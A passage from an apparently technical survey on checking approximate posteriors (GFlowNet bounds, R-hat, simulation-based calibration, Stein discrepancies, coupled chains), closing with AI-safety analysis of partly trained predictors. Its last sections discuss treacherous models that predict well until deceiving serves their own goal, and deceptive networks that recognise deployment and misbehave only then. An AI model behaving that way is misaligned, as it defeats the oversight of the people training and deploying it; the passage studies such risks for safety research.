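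A steady loss can be a worse sign than a spike. Lei and colleagues trained GFlowNets on a four-dimensional grid with 16 modes and 32 positions along each side. Trajectory balance and flow matching each ended with a total variation distance of 0.9375, exactly the distance that results from covering one of the 16 modes. Training was smoother on this grid than on a smaller one, where the networks kept discovering modes. Detailed balance did much better on the large grid, with a distance of 0.34. Even a perfect sampler would have scored about 0.31, because the distance was estimated from only 100,000 samples. The weighted loss from da Silva and colleagues did badly even on the smaller grid, with a distance of 0.94, against 0.14 for ordinary detailed balance.

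Lei and colleagues then derived a guarantee in the other direction. If $|h(\tau)|\le r$ on every trajectory, then $\hat Z$ is within a factor of $e^r$ of the true total. The network therefore gives every object at least $e^{-2r}$ times its correct probability, and

$$\mathrm{TV}\le 1-e^{-2r}.$$

For $r=0.1$, the distance is at most 0.18 and no mode can lose more than 18% of its probability. When the loss is defined on single steps, errors can add up along a trajectory. If the error at each step is at most 0.01 and trajectories have up to 100 steps, the bound on the distance rises to 0.86.

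Nobody can check every trajectory in a large graph, so Lei and colleagues also provide a certificate based on sampling. The developer draws $m$ objects from the target distribution, traces a trajectory back from each using $P_B$, and generates another $n$ trajectories with the network. If all of them satisfy $|h(\tau)|\le r$, then with confidence $1-2\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{TV}\le e^{2r}-1+\Big(\frac1m+\frac1n\Big)\ln\frac1\alpha .$$

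With $r=0.1$ and 1,000 trajectories of each kind, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.23, regardless of the graph's size. But the certificate requires samples from the target, and a developer who could produce those would have little need for a GFlowNet. Lei and colleagues instead use a collection of the best objects found so far. The certificate then covers only the relative probabilities within that collection, not modes that the search has not found.

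The Stable GFlowNets training method limits spikes by adding the same artificial flow to both sides of the ratio in $h$, which somewhat weakens the accuracy guarantee. On a task with 8,967 high-reward RNA sequences, 100,000 samples from the trained network contained 704 of them on average, compared with 592 for ordinary trajectory balance. A longer run, which combined the method with another that directs training towards high-loss trajectories, found 8,858. Because the high-reward sequences were known, this is strong evidence that exploration can work, but most applications have no such list.

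### The coverage ratio

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, replace the condition on every trajectory with one on the average loss. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of trajectories used in training and $L$ the average loss under it. Let $p_F$ be the network's distribution over trajectories. Let $p_B$ be the distribution from drawing an object from the target and tracing a trajectory back with $P_B$. Their Theorem 3.2 uses two further quantities, which for trajectory balance are

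$$c=\sum_\tau|p_F(\tau)-p_B(\tau)|,\qquad \kappa=\max_\tau\frac{|p_F(\tau)-p_B(\tau)|}{c\,\mu(\tau)} .$$

The coverage ratio $\kappa$ is large if training rarely samples trajectories on which the network and the target disagree. With $q$ for the network's distribution over finished objects and $\pi$ for the target, the theorem is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)\;\le\;c\sqrt{2\kappa L}.$$

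The sum on the left is the symmetric KL divergence. For whole trajectories, it equals the sum of $(p_F-p_B)\ln(p_F/p_B)$. The logarithm is $h(\tau)$ plus a constant, and the constant cancels because both distributions sum to one. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the remaining sum by the average of $h^2$, and $\kappa$ converts that average into an average over the training distribution. Considering only finished objects instead of whole trajectories can't increase either KL divergence.

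For trajectory balance, $c$ is never more than 2. With $c=2$ and an average loss of 0.01, the bound is 0.28 nats if $\kappa=1$ and 2.8 nats if $\kappa=100$. These bounds guarantee a total variation distance of at most 0.27 and 0.84, respectively. If $\kappa$ is 100 times larger, the loss must be 100 times smaller to give the same guarantee. If training never samples a trajectory on which the network and the target differ, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

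The theorem gives a valid bound for both of the earlier failures. For the network that almost never starts with B, $L$ is only 0.0001, but $\kappa$ is about 500,000. The bound is 12.7 nats, and the true symmetric KL divergence is 5.3. For the graph network with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, $c$ is 0.8, $\kappa$ is 1 and $L$ is 0.60. The bound is 0.88 nats, which exactly equals the true divergence, so no general bound in terms of $c$, $\kappa$ and $L$ can be tighter there.

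Lei and colleagues describe their results as the first to connect GFlowNet losses to total variation distance, but Hu and colleagues point out that a 2025 paper had already bounded this distance using an average squared error and a measure of coverage. Hu and colleagues' own theorem extends the idea to several losses and training distributions. Unlike Lei and colleagues' bound, it allows some trajectories to be inaccurate, but it requires knowing how well training covers them.

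### The error that gradients cannot see

Training can stop while the loss is still positive if the gradient is zero. Hu and colleagues therefore split $h$ into two parts. The first is a combination of the changes in $h$ that small adjustments to the network's weights could produce on the training trajectories. The second, the residual, is orthogonal to all those changes and contributes nothing to the gradient.

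In the example with rewards of 0.1 and 0.9, the graph network can't treat the two steps differently, so training can only change $\hat Z$, which moves $h$ by the same amount on both trajectories. At the lowest achievable loss, $h$ is 1.10 on one trajectory and $-1.10$ on the other. Raising $\hat Z$ would reduce the loss on one trajectory at the same rate as it increased the loss on the other, so the gradient is zero and the residual is all of $h$.

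For a finite graph, the residual is always zero if the model stores a separate adjustable number for each flow or probability. Practical GFlowNets use neural networks because their graphs are too large for that. A neural network may have a nonzero residual even if some setting of its weights would be exactly right, because the residual depends on what small changes to the current weights can do.

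Training by gradient descent on random batches, with step sizes that shrink in proportion to $1/t$, then has a finite-time bound. If $S_T$ is the symmetric KL divergence after $T$ steps and $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the size of the residual throughout training, then

$$\mathbb E[S_T]\le C\,\bar\epsilon+\frac{C}{\sqrt{T+t_0}}$$

for some constants $C$ and $t_0$. Cutting the second term by a factor of ten takes about 100 times as many steps, while the first doesn't shrink at all. This bound applies to the network at step $T$. An earlier analysis, *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025), proved rates for the smallest gradient seen at any point in training. Hu and colleagues note that it used different losses from the squared log-ratios in common GFlowNet software, so its rates don't apply to those.

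The bound has demanding conditions. The loss must be smooth, the coverage ratio must stay below a fixed limit at every step, and the effect of each relevant direction in weight space on $h$ must stay above a fixed minimum. If the training distribution changes along with the network, it must not change too fast, and mixing in a fixed amount of exploration or replaying old trajectories can help. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions, including coverage, still need checking in practice, particularly for neural networks.

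### What a developer could measure

A unique-optimum result does not describe a network with a loss of 0.01. Theorem 3.2 gives a bound for that network, and the finite-time theorem describes how the bound improves with training. A developer needs the following quantities to calculate a number from either theorem.

| Quantity | Can a developer measure it? |
|---|---|
| Average loss $L$ | Yes, by sampling training trajectories, unless very rare ones account for most of it |
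| Factor $c$ | Unnecessary for trajectory balance, because it is at most 2 |
| Coverage ratio $\kappa$ | Not directly, because it depends on the target's own distribution over trajectories |
| Residual | At the current weights, in principle, but only on the trajectories that training samples |
| Constants $C$ and $t_0$ | Not usually, because they depend on limits that must hold throughout training |

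The finite-time theorem therefore resembles the universal learning rates in classification. It shows how fast the error bound shrinks, but a developer can't use it to calculate when to stop. Theorem 3.2 comes closer to a usable certificate, since only $\kappa$ is missing.

Drawing half the training trajectories from the network and half from $p_B$ keeps $\kappa$ at or below $2/c$, and an average loss of 0.01 then guarantees a symmetric KL divergence of at most 0.28 nats. This scheme again requires samples from the target. Developers who simulate tasks from a prior, as for prior-data fitted networks, have such samples, because the hidden parameters behind each simulated data set are an exact sample from the posterior for those data. Nobody has samples from a posterior over causal models given real records of the world, so a developer would need some other argument that training covers the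 hypotheses that matter for safety.

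## How far an approximate posterior can be checked after a finite run

After stopping a sampler or training an approximation, a statistician has to judge the result without the exact posterior for comparison. Some standard checks test the output for signs of trouble, and others estimate or bound the error. Each can pass despite some kind of error, most often a missing mode.

### Comparing chains with R-hat

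R-hat compares several Markov chains that start in different places. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, give the usual formula. The program cuts each chain in half, so that slow drift within a chain shows up too. For each quantity of interest, it calculates the average variance within the half-chains, $W$, and the variance between their means, $V$. With $N$ draws in each half-chain,

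$$\widehat R=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{N-1}{N}W+V}{W}} .$$

If the chains agree, $V$ is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1. In the earlier mixture of two Gaussians centred at $-6$ and $6$, if two of four chains are in each mode, $W$ is about 1 and $V$ about 41, so R-hat is 6.5 and the failure is obvious. If all four chains are in the left mode, R-hat is 1.00 even though the chains have missed half the distribution.

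The starting points therefore matter a lot. If 10% of them lead to the second mode, all four chains miss it 66% of the time. If only 1% do, it takes about 300 chains to have a 95% chance that at least one finds it. The share of starting points that lead to a mode can be small even when that mode holds most of the posterior probability, because a narrow mode attracts few chains.

Vehtari and colleagues also found two cases where the older version of R-hat stayed near 1 despite errors it should have caught. In the first, one of four chains had a third of the variance of the others. In the second, the target had infinite variance and one chain was two units away from the rest. Their replacement applies the formula to the ranks of the draws instead of their values, and again to the draws' distances from the median. They recommend lowering the usual threshold from 1.1 to 1.01 and running at least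 four chains.

They also recommend an effective sample size above 400. When modes are well separated, their estimate of the effective sample size is close to the number of modes the chains found. An estimate of 2 from thousands of draws is a clear warning, but the estimate can be large if every chain is in the same mode.

Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local $\hat{R}$ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, call diagnosing convergence "an essentially unsolved problem". Their local $\hat{R}$ checks the chains' agreement at each quantile separately and catches some failures that other versions of $\hat{R}$ miss, but it still compares the chains only with one another.

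### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests an inference method on problems with known answers. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a true parameter value from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Run the method on those data to get $L$ independent posterior draws.
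3. Count how many of the draws are below the true value. This count is the true value's rank.
4. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Given the simulated data, the true value is a draw from the exact posterior. If the method is exact, the true value and the $L$ draws are $L+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, so every rank from 0 to $L$ is equally likely and the histogram is flat. A U shape indicates posteriors that are too narrow, a hump indicates posteriors that are too wide, and a slope indicates bias. For the factorized approximation with a variance of 0.19 instead of 1, about 39% of the ranks would fall in the outer 5% of the range.

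A method that ignores the data and returns the prior also produces a flat histogram. The true value and the $L$ draws all come independently from the prior, so every rank is equally likely. Such a method would also pass the coverage tests that exposed overconfident amortized posteriors.

SBC misses this failure only if the ranked quantity depends on the parameters alone. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) show this in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, correcting several papers that had concluded SBC could never detect the failure. They also rank the likelihood of the simulated data under each parameter value. Suppose the prior is standard normal and each data set has 100 observations with noise of variance 1. The true value gives the data a higher likelihood than a draw from the prior does about 96% of the time, so its rank is nearly always close to the top.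 In their own test with a two-parameter model, the problem was clear after a handful of simulations.

The same quantity quickly revealed the error in an approximation that had the right distribution for each parameter but no correlation between them. Smaller errors are harder to find. When a method left out one of 20 data points, the joint likelihood gave little sign of the error even after 1,000 simulations, although the likelihood of the omitted point alone revealed it fairly quickly. Modrák and colleagues prove that for any given error, some quantity will reveal it, but the quantity in their proof is the ratio of the correct posterior density to the method's, which nobody can calculate without the correct posterior.

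The histogram also averages over simulated data sets, so it can miss rare failures. If a method fails on 1% of data sets and always gives the true value rank 0 there, 1,000 simulations sorted into 20 bins will have about ten extra counts in a bin that should have about 50, with a standard deviation of 7. A failure on one data set in 1,000 would add only about one count, too few to detect. Errors can also cancel, as when a method overestimates a parameter on half the data sets and underestimates it on the rest.

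SBC can also help repair an approximation. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (*Approximate posterior recalibration*, 2026) use the simulations to choose a single factor by which to stretch every posterior around its mean. When they deliberately made posteriors three times too narrow, one version of the method recovered a factor of 3.08. A single factor restores the average calibration, but if the error differs between data sets, it leaves some posteriors too narrow and others too wide.

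### Calibration near the observed data

Someone with one real data set mostly wants to know whether inference works on that data set. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore draws the "true" parameters from the posterior for the observed data. It then simulates new data from each draw, runs the method on the observed and new data together, and ranks the parameters as before.

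They tried this on a model of 50 groups with five observations each, which an analyst can write in two mathematically equivalent ways. In 500 simulations from the prior, neither version showed a problem. Posterior SBC found errors in one version on a data set with large differences between groups, and in the other on a data set with small differences. The sampler's ordinary warnings, including R-hat, also indicated trouble in these cases, but didn't show that the second version overestimated the differences between groups.

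A method can also pass posterior SBC when it would fail prior SBC. In a model of hares and lynxes, simulations from the prior suggested a calibration problem because many produced unrealistic populations that were hard to analyse, but inference was well calibrated near the historical data. Posterior SBC takes only seconds for an amortized network.

When parameters are drawn from the posterior, the second run has to include the original data as well as the new data simulated from those parameters. Cai and colleagues show that exact inference can otherwise look miscalibrated. For example, suppose the prior is standard normal and a single observation with noise variance 1 equals 2, so the posterior mean is 1. If the second run uses only the new data, its posterior means average 0.5, while the parameters that generated those data average 1.

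Posterior SBC can fail to detect a missing mode. A sampler that never leaves one mode is biased but remains consistent as more data arrive, which Säilynoja and colleagues think very unlikely for a biased method. Its output is the exact posterior for a different prior that gives no probability to anything outside that mode. The parameters drawn from this output and the draws from the second run all lie in the mode, so the ranks are uniform for any quantity. In the study of hares and lynxes, the posterior had a second mode with very little probability. The team deliberately started its chains in the main mode, and the check passed.

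Other local checks use simulations to estimate how calibration varies with the data. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, describes the local coverage test, which fits a regression to predict ranks from the observation. A user can then estimate coverage for the real observation. According to the guide, a reliable ordinary SBC test takes 1,000 to 10,000 simulations. A local test also depends on how accurate its regression is near the real observation, where there may be few simulations.

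*Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) recommends testing separate regions of the data, so that errors in different regions can't cancel. It also proposes a check that takes less compute, in which a sampler starts from the true parameters of each simulated data set and takes one or more steps. Exact updates leave the joint distribution of parameters and data unchanged, so a systematic shift indicates an error. But the distribution also stays unchanged under a correct Markov chain that never crosses between modes, or a program that never changes the parameters. The check therefore tests whether the updates are correct but gives no evidence about mixing time.

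### Pareto k-hat

For a variational approximation $q$, an analyst can test how well importance reweighting would work. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, draw $S$ samples from $q$ and calculate the ratio $r=w(\theta)/q(\theta)$ for each, where $w$ is the prior times the likelihood. They then fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest ratios (300 of them if $S$ is 10,000). The fitted shape parameter is $\hat k$. It estimates

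$$k=\inf\big\{k'>0:\ \mathbb E_q\big[r^{1/k'}\big]<\infty\big\}.$$

A large $k$ means that a few samples have very large ratios, typically because $q$ is too narrow. The ratios have infinite variance when $k$ is above 0.5. Yao and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as good and values up to 0.7 as usable, and warn against relying on the approximation above that. The earlier factorized approximation to two unknowns with a correlation of 0.9 has $k=0.9$, so this check correctly rejects it.

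In a regression with 100 inputs, $\hat k$ was 0.61 after careful optimization but 4.4 when training stopped at the software's default tolerance. On a leukemia data set with 7,129 features and 72 observations, it was 9.8, and the approximation had missed a mode. The diagnostic takes little extra computation and applies to the data set at hand, while SBC requires repeating the inference many times.

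Yao and colleagues also give an example in which it fails. If the posterior has isolated modes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and $q$ matches the first exactly, every sample has nearly the same ratio, and $\hat k$ indicates a perfect fit. More samples wouldn't help, because the two modes in this example have equal variances, so all the moments of $r$ are finite and $k$ is exactly zero. Ordinary SBC could detect the missing mode, because the true parameters are drawn from the prior and will sometimes fall in that mode.

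Less extreme errors occur in both directions. Huggins and colleagues found poor approximations with small $\hat k$. In simulations of penalized regression, *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) found no clear link between higher $\hat k$ and worse predictions, although higher values went with prediction intervals that were too wide. This is unsurprising because $\hat k$ describes the whole joint distribution, while a user may need only a few averages.

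*A Targeted Accuracy Diagnostic for Variational Approximations* (2023) tests individual averages computed from a variational approximation $q$. The diagnostic runs many short Markov chains from samples of $q$ and measures how far a chosen average moves, which gives a lower bound on the error in that average. If the average moves a lot, the approximation was clearly wrong. If it doesn't move, the approximation may be right, or the chains may have been too short to reach another mode of the posterior.

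### Stein discrepancies

Stein discrepancies can test any set of samples, including samples from a Markov chain without an accept-or-reject step. They rely on an identity that holds for any smooth function $g$ that doesn't grow too fast. In one dimension it is

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[g'(x)+g(x)\,(\ln\pi)'(x)\big]=0 .$$

Only the slope of $\ln\pi$ appears, so the unknown constant $Z$ drops out. For a standard normal target, the slope is $-x$, and choosing $g(x)=x$ gives the average of $1-x^2$. Samples with mean 0 and variance 0.19 would give 0.81 instead of zero. The Stein discrepancy is the largest absolute value of this average over a chosen set of functions $g$. *Measuring Sample Quality with Stein's Method* (2015) turned this into a practical measure of sample quality, and *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels* (2017) developed a version that uses kernels, functions that measure the similarity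 of two points.

Whether the discrepancy detects non-convergence depends on the set of functions used. According to *Stein's Method Meets Computational Statistics* (2021), in three or more dimensions two popular kernels, Gaussian and Matérn, can fail to detect that samples are not converging, even for a normal target. Other kernels guarantee that the discrepancy goes to zero only if the samples converge to the target. This guarantee is also asymptotic, and it can mean little for a finite sample when the target has isolated modes.

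Near the left peak of the two-Gaussian target, $\ln\pi$ is the logarithm of the left mode's weight plus the logarithm of a normal density. The weight is constant, so it doesn't affect the slope of $\ln\pi$. The slope depends on the weights only in the valley between the modes, where practically no samples fall. With peaks at $-6$ and $6$, changing the weights from 50/50 to 90/10 gives a total variation distance of 0.4, but the Fisher divergence (the average squared difference in slope) is only about $5\times10^{-8}$. *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method* (2026) shows that the Fisher divergence is a special case of a Stein discrepancy.

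*Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022) illustrates this problem with a "cautionary tale" in which two modes are far apart and its measure detects wrong weights only with a very large sample. The problem also occurs on discrete spaces. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) finds that a discrete version of the Fisher divergence barely changes with the weights in a mixture of two well-separated Poisson distributions. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that comparing higher derivatives doesn't help.

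One remedy is to move both the samples and the target with a Markov process before comparing them. *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2023) reports that this makes tests much more sensitive to wrong mode weights. But in one experiment with missing modes, only one of the test's two versions rejected the samples. The process has to carry samples into the missing region, which requires some way of finding it.

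### Benchmarks with known mode weights

On an artificial target, a researcher can measure the weight of each mode directly. Grenioux, Noble and Gabrié argue in *Improving the evaluation of samplers on multi-modal targets* (2025) that developers of new samplers should do this routinely. They tested common methods on a target with two Gaussian modes, weighted 2/3 and 1/3, while increasing the number of dimensions and the distance between the modes. For each setting, they made 48 estimates of the first mode's weight, each from 8,192 samples.

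A local Markov chain stayed in its starting mode once a substantial barrier separated the modes. Variational inference with a single Gaussian always collapsed to one mode, and a normalizing flow did so in all but the easiest cases. The results of these failures had zero variance across repetitions, which could easily be mistaken for precision. For example, a sampler stuck in the heavier mode gives that mode a weight of 100% every time, when the correct weight is 67%.

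Tempering and a related method that reweights samples along a sequence of flattened targets both recovered the weights in moderate dimensions, but got worse as dimension and distance increased together. A diffusion-based sampler did best in high dimensions, but every method had been tuned using samples from the true target, which a user wouldn't have. Failure on such a simple target is good evidence against a sampler, but success is weaker evidence for it because finding all the modes of an unfamiliar target is a separate problem, which the paper notes is NP-hard in general.

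### Bounds from both directions

Bidirectional Monte Carlo bounds the normalizing constant $Z$ from below and above. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) obtains the lower bound with annealed importance sampling. A run starts with a draw from the prior, passes through a sequence of distributions that gradually bring in the likelihood, and ends with an approximate posterior draw. Each run also computes a weight $w$ whose average is exactly $Z$, so the average of $\ln w$ is at most $\ln Z$.

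For the upper bound, the program starts from an exact posterior draw and runs the sequence backwards. With real data nobody has such a draw, but with simulated data the true parameters are one. If $F$ is the distribution of whole forward runs and $R$ that of whole reverse runs, then

$$\mathbb E_F[\ln w]=\ln Z-\mathrm{KL}(F\,\|\,R),\qquad \mathbb E_R[\ln w]=\ln Z+\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,F).$$

The gap between the two averages is the symmetric KL divergence between forward and reverse runs. Looking only at the final draw of a forward run can't increase this divergence, so the gap also limits how far that draw's distribution is from the posterior. If the averages are $-1{,}050.2$ and $-1{,}049.9$, the gap is 0.3 nats and the total variation distance is at most 0.27.

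The reverse runs can reveal modes that the forward runs never reach. Suppose the posterior for each simulated data set has such a mode, with 10% of the probability. The true parameters then fall in that mode for about one data set in ten, and a reverse run started there gives a much higher estimate of $\ln Z$. With 50 simulated data sets, the chance that this happens at least once is 99.5%. If the mode instead had probability $10^{-6}$, 50 data sets would almost certainly not reveal it.

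This is a clear advantage over the upper bound that Huggins and colleagues estimate from samples of $q$ alone. However, the result applies to simulated data, so an analyst has to assume that the sampler works about as well on the real data, which may be unlike anything the model tends to produce.

### Chains that meet

Coupled chains give an estimated upper bound for the actual data. *Estimating Convergence of Markov chains with L-Lag Couplings* (Biswas, Jacob and Vanetti, 2019) runs two copies of a chain, with one $L$ steps ahead of the other. Each copy on its own follows the usual rules, but the program correlates their random choices so that they can land on exactly the same state. After that they stay together. Let $\tau$ be the step at which the leading chain meets the other, and $q_t$ the distribution of a chain after $t$ steps. The distance to the target is at most the sum of the distances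 between successive distributions $L$ steps apart, and each of those is at most the probability that the chains haven't met yet:

$$\mathrm{TV}(q_t,\pi)\le\sum_{j\ge1}\mathrm{TV}\big(q_{t+(j-1)L},\,q_{t+jL}\big)\le\sum_{j\ge1}\Pr(\tau>t+jL).$$

The program estimates the last sum by running many independent pairs. If $L$ is 1,000 and 20 of 100 pairs meet between steps 1,500 and 1,800 while the rest meet earlier, the estimated bound is 0.2 at step 500 and zero from step 800.

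The inequality is exact, but an estimate from a finite number of pairs can fall far below the true sum. Suppose all the chains start near the left peak of the two-Gaussian target with $m=6$ and usually meet about 1,000 steps after the lag. At most about one pair in 20,000 would have a chain that crossed to the other mode first. Such a pair would take tens of millions of steps to meet, and these rare delays keep the true sum above the actual distance of 0.5. With 1,000 pairs, there is at least a 95% chance that no such pair appears, and the estimated bound then falls to zero. Starting the chains far apart helps for the same reason it does with R-hat.

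### What is computationally hard about detecting convergence

Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010), in *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*, ask whether any diagnostic could work for every chain. Their diagnostic receives the chain's full rule for choosing the next state, a starting state, a time $t$ and a correct upper bound $t_{\max}$ on the mixing time. It only has to distinguish chains that are within a total variation distance of $1/4-\delta$ of their target by time $t$ from chains that are still further than $1/4+\delta$ away at a later time $ct$. It may give any answer for other chains, and its running time may grow polynomially with $t$, $t_{\max}$ and the length of the rule.

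Even this problem is hard for the complexity class SZK, so an efficient diagnostic would also solve problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. The result requires $t_{\max}$ to be several times larger than $ct$. If the diagnostic must consider the worst starting state instead of a given one, the problem is coNP-hard, which makes it at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. With no polynomial limit on the times involved, it is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder still.

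The proof for a given starting state uses two programs, A and B, that each produce random outputs. The chain first draws an output from A, then occasionally replaces it with a new one from A or B with equal probability. If A and B have the same distribution, the chain has converged after one step. If their outputs never overlap and replacements come about once in 500 steps, the distance from the target takes around 350 steps to fall to 1/4. To tell whether one step was enough, a diagnostic would therefore have to determine whether the two programs differ, which is the problem believed to be hard.

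However, this chain is easy to sample from, since a few thousand steps bring it close to its target in either case. In general, a user who knows $t_{\max}$ and can run the chain for that long needs no diagnostic. Certifying a shorter run is hard, and most users want to do this because they have no practical bound on the mixing time.

The coNP proof is further from ordinary practice. Its chain moves among candidate solutions to a formula and stays for a long time at any that satisfy it. If the formula has 100 variables and one solution, which the chain takes about a million steps to leave, that solution has a probability of only about $4\times10^{-25}$ under the target, and the chain is slow only if it starts there.

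Assuming the usual conjectures in complexity theory, these theorems rule out a diagnostic that works efficiently on every chain. But a particular family of chains can have structure that makes it easy to tell how long a run is enough. For a log-concave target with known limits on its curvature, a user can calculate a sufficient number of steps in advance. Bhatnagar and colleagues also mention chains with proved bounds on convergence time for estimating volumes, counting matchings in graphs and some problems in physics. Their results are also asymptotic. They describe how the work grows with the size of the chain's description, so they don't imply that any particular posterior is hard to check.

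### Assumptions and blind spots

| Check | What it requires | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| R-hat | Several chains with varied starting points | A mode that no chain entered |
| SBC from the prior | A simulator and many repeated runs | Failures on rare data sets, errors that cancel, and a method that returns the prior (unless the ranked quantity uses the data) |
| Posterior SBC | Repeated runs on observed and simulated data together | A mode that the method always leaves out |
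| Local coverage test | Many simulations and a regression on the data | Errors where the regression has too few similar simulations |
| Pareto $\hat k$ | A formula for prior times likelihood, and samples from $q$ | Modes that $q$ doesn't reach |
| Stein discrepancy | The slope of the log target, and a suitable set of functions | Missing isolated modes and wrong mode weights |
| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | Simulated data with known parameters, and a formula for prior times likelihood | Very rare modes, and failures specific to the real data |
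| Coupled chains | A way to make two chains meet, and many pairs | Slow mixing that shows up only in rare pairs |

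## Whether a predictor is safe before it has converged

Even if a guardrail running on the exact posterior would be safe, developers can only deploy a network that partly matches that posterior. Such a network could be more dangerous than either an untrained network or an exact Predictor. Few people would act on an untrained network's answers, and an exact Predictor recognizes hazards as well as the data allow. A partly trained network may be accurate enough for people to rely on it but wrong about which actions cause harm. For example, a network might predict an engineer's next steps by inferring the engineer's goal and planning towards it. If it infers the goal slightly wrong, it can produce a competent plan for an outcome the engineer doesn't want.

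A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment Prospectus* (2021) argued that if the objective, data and prior are right in combination, the global optimum is safe, and the only remaining problem is that an imperfect search for it could be manipulated.

### Bayesian bounds and gradient descent

Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) announced a finite-time bound for a Bayesian learner that imitates a human demonstrator. The learner keeps many models of the demonstrator and queries the demonstrator when plausible models disagree. Any event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout is provably unlikely with the learner in charge, even though the learner starts out knowing nothing. The bound assumes that the true model has positive prior probability. It is meant to limit the damage from a treacherous model, which predicts well until a wrong prediction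 serves its own goal.

In the discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked how often the learner would need help. If many bad models would each fail at a different moment, the number of requests could be as high as one over the correct model's prior probability, which Christiano put below $2^{-10^{14}}$. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, sketched an answer for the case of two possible actions and deterministic models. Suppose treacherous models have a total prior probability of at most $\varepsilon$ and the correct model has at least $\delta$. For each action, the learner adds up the prior probability of the surviving models that predict it. It acts without help only if one action leads by more than $\varepsilon$ or no surviving model predicts the other. The number of requests is then roughly $\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\varepsilon/\delta$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1% and $\delta$ at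 0.01%, that is about 105. Christiano accepted the analysis but thought that $\varepsilon/\delta$ might well be $2^{100}$ or more, which would mean at least about $10^{30}$ requests.

Christiano also doubted that the method would carry over to neural networks. Training a network resembles a search for the single most probable model, so there would be no other models whose predictions could differ from its own.

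Sceptics in the discussion added that more computing power would not change this. Exact Bayesian inference needs so much computation that, with any realistic amount, a developer gets better results from gradient descent, which searches locally and has no error bound. If a deceptive network fits the training data and is easier to find than a correct one, the existence of the correct one doesn't help. Repeating the training may not help either, because networks trained in the same way tend to make the same errors.

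The defenders replied that any learning method that works well must satisfy some error bound for a broad prior, and in that sense approximates Bayesian inference. They said random restarts or added noise could supply several plausible models to compare. They also suggested training a network on synthetic environments drawn from a prior, and rewarding it for abstaining when unsure. If the real world is like one more draw from that prior, a deceptive network can't behave well in training and misbehave only in deployment, because nothing distinguishes the two. The sceptics answered that a competitive system would have to see real data, which would let it recognise deployment. Both sides eventually accepted that the proposal depends on the real world resembling a draw from the prior, but they still disagreed about whether that is realistic.

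Results on prior-data fitted networks support parts of both positions. These networks train on synthetic tasks of this kind and mostly match the exact posterior. Their disagreements in rare settings could serve as a warning. But their tasks are much simpler than modelling the world.

### Theorem 5.26

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* contains the main attempt at a finite-time guarantee for Scientist AI. It treats training as a random process, because the initial weights and data order are random, and bounds the chance that this process produces a dangerous Predictor. This avoids the dispute above because it does not treat gradient descent as Bayesian inference.

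A Predictor $Q$ is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm by more than the acceptable amount, $a_H(Q)>A_{\text{safe}}$. Let $\mathcal A$ be the set of dangerous Predictors and $\nu_t$ the distribution of Predictors after $t$ training steps, so that $\nu_0$ is the distribution at initialization. The paper divides the possible values of the training loss into intervals of equal width. The Predictors with a loss in one interval form a loss band, $B$. Two numbers then describe the danger:

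- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band at initialization, $\max_B \nu_0(\mathcal A\mid B)$.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can multiply that share. Requirement 5.23 is that $\nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(\mathcal A\mid B)$ for every band and every step.

The paper also assumes that training never produces a kind of Predictor that had no chance of appearing at initialization. The theorem is

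$$\nu_t(\mathcal A)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}\quad\text{for every }t,$$

and the proof takes one line. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is an average over the bands, weighted by how often training is in each:

$$\nu_t(\mathcal A)=\sum_B \nu_t(\mathcal A\mid B)\,\nu_t(B)\le\sum_B C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(\mathcal A\mid B)\,\nu_t(B)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}\sum_B\nu_t(B)=C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} .$$

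If at most one Predictor in 100 million is dangerous in any band at initialization, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, then the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 100,000.

Unlike the limit result, this bound holds even if the Predictor has not converged. It compares Predictors only with others that have about the same loss, so a low loss does not count as evidence of safety. This is sensible because missing a mode can increase the loss only slightly.

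The bound applies to each step separately, though. With a bound of one in a million, every run of a million steps could still pass through a dangerous Predictor. This matters if a developer chooses which step to deploy after looking at the results, because picking the best of 1,000 saved versions could make the chance of choosing a dangerous one up to 1,000 times the bound.

### How much depends on $C_{\text{bad}}$

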